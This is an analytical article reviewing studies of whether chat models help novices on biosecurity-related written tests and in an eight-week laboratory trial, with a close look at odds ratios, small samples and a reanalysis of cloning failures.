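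The tasks came from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. Participants with access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Stronger models have since replaced these. The other participants had to avoid all AI, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone worked only on a computer, whereas METR (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory.

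The participants wrote their own prompts, but they worked from questions written by specialists, which they could paste in unchanged. Some participants also had experience in prompt engineering or testing models. An ordinary user with a half-formed question would probably do worse.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

After a statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, although 17% is 3.4 times 5%. A commentary by a University of Virginia author, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), repeats the figure as roughly four times.

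The 4.16 is an odds ratio. If p is the share of correct answers, the odds are

p/(1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% is equivalent to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, which is 18%. With the same 5% starting point, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, gives accuracies of 12% to 27%, so novices with models were between 2.4 and 5.3 times as accurate.

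An odds ratio and a ratio of success rates differ more when success is common. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. The odds ratio was 7.0, but the students with a model were correct only 2.4 times as often.

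The adjusted figure of 17% also looks low beside the unadjusted scores. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. The adjusted figure is probably the accuracy on a typical question, which is lower than the average over all questions if many are nearly impossible and a few are easy.

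On the longest task, the models did not help. Novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the research article the task was based on, so the models could no longer help by finding the right information.

### Did novices really beat experts?

Novices using models outscored human experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The novices scored 27.7% in virology, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology methods, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

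The experts, however, had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90. The experts could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, so extra time might have raised their scores considerably. The results show that novices with several models and more time can answer some questions that experts can't answer under a shorter limit.

### The same models did better alone

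Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions directly to the models, zero-shot. On the multiple-choice tests, they supplied the specialist's question with all its answer options.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

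Scale AI's summary of the study compares novices who used models with the best model working alone, which is a demanding comparison because a novice could not know in advance which model would be best. But by the researchers' count, novices with models beat even the average model on only two of the eight benchmarks. On most of the other six, they would have done better by copying a randomly chosen model's answers.

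The novices' success on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people improve on the models. Their score of 27.8% corresponds to 5 correct answers out of 18, about one more than the best model's score would correspond to. A few participants had also found some of the exam's questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

Chance could explain the models' lead on LAB-Bench, but it is less likely to explain a similar pattern on most of the tests. The molecular biology test used 40 questions. If the models answered the same 40 and the two scores are otherwise unrelated, the standard error of the 24-point gap is about 10 points, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors. For LAB-Bench, with 28 questions, it is only 1.4. A bigger worry is that the same ten people answered all these questions. Ten other novices might have used the models much better or much worse.

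### Where the good answers went

Novices may have accepted many of the models' wrong answers, but this can't explain why they scored below the models. Someone who pastes in every question and copies every reply will make the same mistakes as the model and get the same score. To score lower, a novice has to get worse answers from the model than the researchers did, or replace good answers with bad ones.

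Poor rewording probably doesn't fully explain the results in this study. According to a language model's labels of the participants' written notes, participants asked a model for a direct answer in 80.5% of cases, for instance by pasting in the question. Zhang and colleagues present this as a share of participants, but the figure matches 62 of 77 cases, and the study had fewer than 77 people, so some people probably count more than once.

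Overruling good answers seems to have hurt the novices' scores more. They tried to verify what a model had told them in 83.1% of cases. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this correlation doesn't prove that deferring helped. People may defer more when a model gives a clear answer, and clear answers may be right more often.

Small changes to a model's answers could lower the score a lot on the molecular biology test, because a participant had to mark every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a list has six statements and the judgments are independent. Someone who judges 89% of statements correctly will get 0.89⁶, or 50%, of the questions right. Someone who judges 80% correctly will get 26% right. The models scored close to the first figure and the novices close to the second, so the novices may have lost half the points by changing only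 about one statement in eleven from right to wrong. LAB-Bench questions have a single correct option, so this doesn't explain the gap there.

In *ChatBench*, a study outside biology, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment with the help of a chatbot. They also gave each question to the models 50 times, with its answer options but no further instructions. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times, users still chose a wrong answer in over 300 conversations with it.

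| GPT-4o's reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% |
| No clear answer | 43% |
| A wrong answer | 21% |

In nearly two-thirds of the failures, the user never received the right answer. In 69% of the failures, the user's first message did not closely reword the question, and it often left out something necessary, such as a number in a math problem. But first messages that didn't closely reword the question may have been almost as common in conversations that went well, since only 34% of all conversations consisted of a closely reworded question, an answer and a user who accepted it.

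The chatbot still helped more than it hurt. When people first tried a question alone, they then corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Users sometimes did better than the model alone, especially with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that made more mistakes. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points more accurate when they worked with users. A model's advantage on a benchmark may therefore be much smaller when people use it.

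### The medical advice trial

The gap between models and their users was widest in a British trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache. They had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the web or went directly to sites they trusted.

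When the researchers gave the full descriptions to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one no more than about 48% of the time.

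The 60-point gap in naming conditions somewhat overstates how much worse users did than the models alone. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on a list drawn up by doctors, so longer answers had more chances to succeed, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer, and the gap was still at least 12 points. On that measure, GPT-4o and Command R+ (a model that searches the web) did significantly better alone than with users. The difference for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

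Relevant conditions were missed both during the conversations and in users' final answers. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the models had the full description. The rate then fell from about 69% in the conversations to less than 34.5% in the final answers. In ChatBench, more of the loss came before the model had given a right answer. The medical chatbots usually offered several possibilities, which gave users more chances to choose a wrong one.

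Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

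### How much of this applies to biology?

People with a medical problem have to decide which facts to mention, and they may not know which ones matter. Someone who asks why an experiment failed has the same difficulty, and could easily leave out the temperature or the age of a chemical. A student who asks why a promoter mutation turns off a gene doesn't, because the question already includes the facts needed to answer it. The medical results are therefore a better guide to troubleshooting questions than to textbook questions.

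Participants' prior knowledge also differed. The medical trial used common conditions, and Britons without a model could rely on experience or the National Health Service website. The novices in the biology study had little knowledge to rely on, as their score of 5% on the virology test shows. This may be why models helped in biology but not in medicine, although users in both studies got less from the models than they could have.

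Bean and colleagues collected the data for their British trial in 2024, before most people used reasoning models, and newer models may cope better with incomplete questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the right level of care in 67.1% of answers to realistic patient messages and 61.2% of answers to minimal ones. The difference was only 5 answers out of 85, and it shrank to 3.5 points when the model could reply in its own format. But language models wrote those messages under a doctor's direction. In the British trial, when a model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Tests without people may therefore miss many of the difficulties that real users have.

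Newer models still have trouble when they must work out for themselves what information is missing. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that could request further details about a patient, one at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Newer models tended to do better.

Users don't always supply the missing facts. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, found that people unintentionally left out context and asked leading questions that invited the model to agree. In interviews for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 9 of 15 people felt the replies sometimes didn't fully answer their questions. Some reworded the question repeatedly. Others told the chatbot to ask for whatever it needed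 to know, and when it sent a long list, they had it ask one question at a time. A novice with a failed experiment could also have the chatbot ask questions, although these interviews don't show whether this makes the answers more accurate.

### Can novices tell a wrong answer from a right one?

In the British trial, users seemed to be slightly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than if they had picked at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Random picking would therefore have made about 34% of the conditions in users' final answers correct, but the actual figure was 38.7%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it may not come from judging the suggestions well, because users could also draw on their own knowledge.

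Laypeople also seem to miss differences in quality that specialists notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions worded as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favorably. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The groups were small, but this result is worrying for anyone who treats a clear explanation as a sign of a correct one.

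Non-experts may find mostly right answers the hardest to judge. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists checked model answers to questions about research in their fields, and five were concerned that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. They were predicting how non-experts would respond, not testing them, but partly right answers were common among the failures on LifeSciBench.

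In the biology study, novices were overconfident. When they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Models made their confidence somewhat more accurate but also made full confidence much more common, so they can increase the number of confident mistakes. For example, if novices were certain of 40 out of 100 answers with models and 20 out of 100 without, then at the study's accuracy they would be certain and wrong 22 times with models and 13 times without.

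### Do a second model and a source help?

A novice who compares models' answers can notice that something is wrong but still not know which answer is right. In 51.9% of cases in the biology study, participants with models were unsure which model to trust. Everyone in that group had access to several models, so we can't tell whether they did better than they would have with one. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because the strongest models tend to miss the same questions, as they did on BioEVAL.

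A cited source can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who answered medical questions first alone and then with a model that cited sources. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model.

| When the model and the physician disagreed | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
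|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician adopted the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

Physicians who thought a source supported the advice accepted far more correct advice, but their acceptance of wrong advice rose even more. The difference between the two rows, which shows how well they told good advice from bad, fell from 26 points to 12. The sources may not have caused all of this, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to decide that a source supported it.

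Following a source still helps when the model is usually right, as it presumably was here, but it could lower a person's accuracy on questions the model often gets wrong. Novices would probably be no better than physicians at noticing that a real article doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In the biology study, novices checked frequently but still did worse than the models alone.

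## Does the help carry over to work in a laboratory?

On written questions, novices with chat models were several times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The one large trial in a real laboratory found no such advantage. Models from mid-2025 may have helped participants with individual tasks, but about as many people finished the whole sequence of work without them as with them. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that novices lack manual skills that a chatbot can't teach. Another is that the models often gave them wrong advice, and a reanalysis published in November 2026 supports this.

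### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many were novices at laboratory work but not at biology.

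The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chat models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Before the assignment, everyone took four hours of training in using models, including prompt engineering. Participants wrote their own prompts during the trial, but they had more preparation than most people who type a plain question into a chat app.

The group with models could use any model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 in August. The separate safety filters were off, so blocked questions can't explain the results. For the other group, firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but could not post questions or message anyone for help.

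Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants had five tasks. The first was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus. Together, these three model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, which is why biosecurity researchers wanted the trial. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

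Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes the success rates.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
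| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign that models help is in cell culture. The 13.5-point gap has a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would give a P value of about 0.1. The group with models did succeed about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts.

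Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was larger, 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because it excludes people after random assignment, and those making little progress may have been more likely to leave. But the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 with models and 12 without.

### Nine people finished

The percentages for the main outcome are based on four successes among 77 people with models and five among 76 without. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

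The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The finding of "no significant difference" is inconclusive about whether models help, at least for the full sequence.

The successes also came from a small set of able participants. About 18% of the internet group succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so this 6.6% completed all three tasks. The main result therefore depended on how many of these few people were randomly assigned to each group.

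Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting many more successes than they got, assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial analyzed with the same kind of test would need roughly 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

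### What the estimate of 1.4 means

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so the tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on those with few. They also allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

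Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a new task with the internet alone. A ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 28% succeed with language models. The interval runs from about 15%, which would mean that language models lower the success rate, to about 52%. According to the statistical model, there is an 85.5% chance that language models increase success.

That is weak evidence for a modest benefit and better evidence against a very large one. The novices' 3.4-fold gain in accuracy on the computer-based tests is above the top of this interval. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it only applies to tasks similar to these five.

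Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them. These leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can show up again at every later step. When they analyzed the furthest step each person reached, they estimated the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

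### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The respondents estimated how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

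| Median forecast | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four successes out of 77 with models give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high. The interval for the internet group is about 3% to 14%, which includes the overall forecast of 12%.

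The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with a model's help, but it is less clear whether they overestimated the relative improvement from using one. Their overall medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and the trial's interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's.

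### Twenty-three prompts a day, and YouTube

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, about one every ten minutes, and searched the web less than the other group. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people who found them helpful could split their votes among several. Still, it makes sense that a video would help, because a novice can read that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. It includes the feel of handling small volumes, the habits that keep samples from becoming contaminated, and the ability to judge cells by eye. People usually learn it by watching someone and practicing.

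A model that can interpret photographs might supply some of it, but 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The photographs may not have helped much, since even the newer models tested on BioBasicsBench had trouble with some everyday laboratory results.

People who used the models more did not clearly do better either. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting good help may take more prompting skill than the participants had. People may also ask more questions when their experiment is going badly, which could hide a real benefit from using the models.

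Over the eight weeks, participants who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while those who didn't became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the first group's disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

In the conversations, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the cloning task they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Exact sequences were also among the models' weakest areas on LifeSciBench. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

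Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on tests about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, explains why such scores can mislead. A model that finds errors added to the text of a published procedure has not shown that it can help a novice whose experiment failed, because the novice may have made the error without noticing and so never mention it.

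### Wrong advice or missing skill?

In the trial, 18% of participants succeeded at cloning with the internet and 16% with models. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed rates of 58.5% and 85.5%, the largest gain for any of the core tasks.

Participants first had to work out which of 17 DNA pieces fit together and which method would join them. This planning takes careful comparison of sequences but no manual skill. They then had to join the pieces in the laboratory.

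At first, nearly all the failures seemed to happen at the hands-on stage. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. That is a success rate of

12/56 = 21%

for the hands-on stage, and it suggests that novices knew what to do but couldn't do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND that undermines this reading. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore relied on participants' notebooks to record what each person used in their last attempt.

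| Stage of the cloning task | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right DNA pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 of the 56 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% for the whole group. The other 27 started with plans that could not succeed, so their failures may not reflect their skill at the bench.

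The new count changes which of the two explanations covers most of the failures. Under the old count, 4 people failed at planning and 44 at the hands-on stage, compared with 31 and 17 under the new count.

Good advice on planning could have doubled the success rate. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would have raised the rate for the whole group from 16% to 32%, but two-thirds of the group would still have failed or never started.

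Even that is probably optimistic. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate could be "as high as" 41% because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a good plan. People who plan carefully may also work carefully. If the 31 had been given good plans but succeeded only half as often as the 29, there would have been about 18 successes in all. The 41% is also imprecise because it comes from only 29 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

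### Objections to both explanations

The recount is based on each person's last attempt. Suppose someone used the right pieces three times, failed each time because of clumsy handling, and then tried different pieces. The recount would classify that person's failure as one of planning, although the original problem was handling. How often this happened matters a good deal because the numbers are so small.

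A novice can also arrive at a wrong plan by misreading good advice, ignoring it or never asking for any. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so that is the most likely cause of many of the wrong choices. But the internet group faced the same choices without models, and slightly more of its members succeeded. The counts of 60, 33, 29 and 12 cover only the group with models. Similar counts for the internet group would show whether bad advice left people worse off than searching the web, or just no better off.

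Cloning is also only one of the core tasks. Only 18% of the group with models succeeded at virus production, and mistakes in choosing DNA pieces can't explain that, because the laboratory supplied the DNA. The models may still have given bad advice about other parts of the work.

The explanation based on missing skill also has problems. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and Hong and colleagues write that they had expected it to be hard for that reason. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a teacher, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. If tacit knowledge were the main barrier, cell culture should have been one of the tasks novices did worst at, and a chatbot should have made little difference.

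Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on their own laboratory experience, they argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology, because foundational skills may be enough to misuse it. They also work at SecureBio, and Mak took part in the reanalysis, so the two publications are not independent.

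Both explanations are probably partly right. At least half of the people who tried cloning had an unworkable plan by the end, but 17 of the 29 with a workable plan also failed. Some of those 17 may have followed bad advice about the hands-on stage, so poor manual skill may not explain all of their failures.

### What poor prompts did

In the reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models handle the low-quality prompts a novice might write much better than mid-2025 models did. The newer models also no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

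Choosing the DNA pieces shows why a poor prompt could make the answer so much worse. The answer depends on the sequences, so a model can't work it out if someone types "which of my DNA pieces go together?" without including them. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to give correct advice when they had enough context, so a specialist who pasted in the full details might have gotten a much better answer from the same model.

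Four hours of training evidently did not teach everyone what information to give a model about a cloning experiment. The training covered prompting in general but used no examples from the study's tasks. Users in the medical advice trial had the same difficulty.

If newer models handle poor prompts better, novices should gain more from the improvement than specialists, whose prompts were already good. But a novice still has to believe the right answer, carry it out, and notice when something has gone wrong. In the computer-based study, novices often did worse than the models they were using, even though the tasks involved no manual work.

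METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. People may need months to learn to use a new model well, and companies may need as long to build convenient tools around it. A short trial could therefore underestimate how much the same model would help a practiced user. But it may overestimate the help to someone who has just opened a chat app, because that person won't have had four hours of training or an equipped laboratory.

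### A pilot with ten people

A smaller study suggests a larger benefit but can't establish it. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five used the reasoning model o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

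On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with o1 completed the day's work, compared with one of the four remaining people without it. If o1 had no effect and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the o1 group about a quarter of the time.

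Everyone who failed could make a second attempt, and one more person in each group succeeded. That brings the totals to four of five with o1 and two of five without it, although the paper gives the second total as three.

Expert help also makes the two groups harder to compare. When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, which for the o1 group could include help writing another prompt. If the internet group got stuck more often, it probably received more help, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The o1 group's results also partly reflect the expert's prompting.

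The observations are more useful than the scores. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, assuming beginners would prefer it to text. Participants found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants then complained that its long, detailed answers took so much reading that they slowed the work down. Answers needed detail to score well in Ackerman's early test, but a beginner in the middle of an experiment may do better with a short one.

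Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail how people use the models. That is reasonable for a study of ten people, but the Active Site trial shows why larger comparisons are useful. Without its internet group, the 69% success rate in cell culture would have looked like strong evidence that the chatbots helped.

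### No trial of the newest models

Neither laboratory study tested the models people use in late 2026. The newest model in the Active Site trial was Claude Opus 4.1, which participants had access to for less than a week. The reanalysis gives some reason to expect a repeat would find a larger benefit, at least in cloning, but it examined advice and did not test how well anyone did laboratory work with a 2026 model.

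Trials are slow, so they have trouble keeping up with new models. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work, and companies released four leading models during it. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything useful.

After Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many of the cloning failures began with the wrong pieces of DNA.
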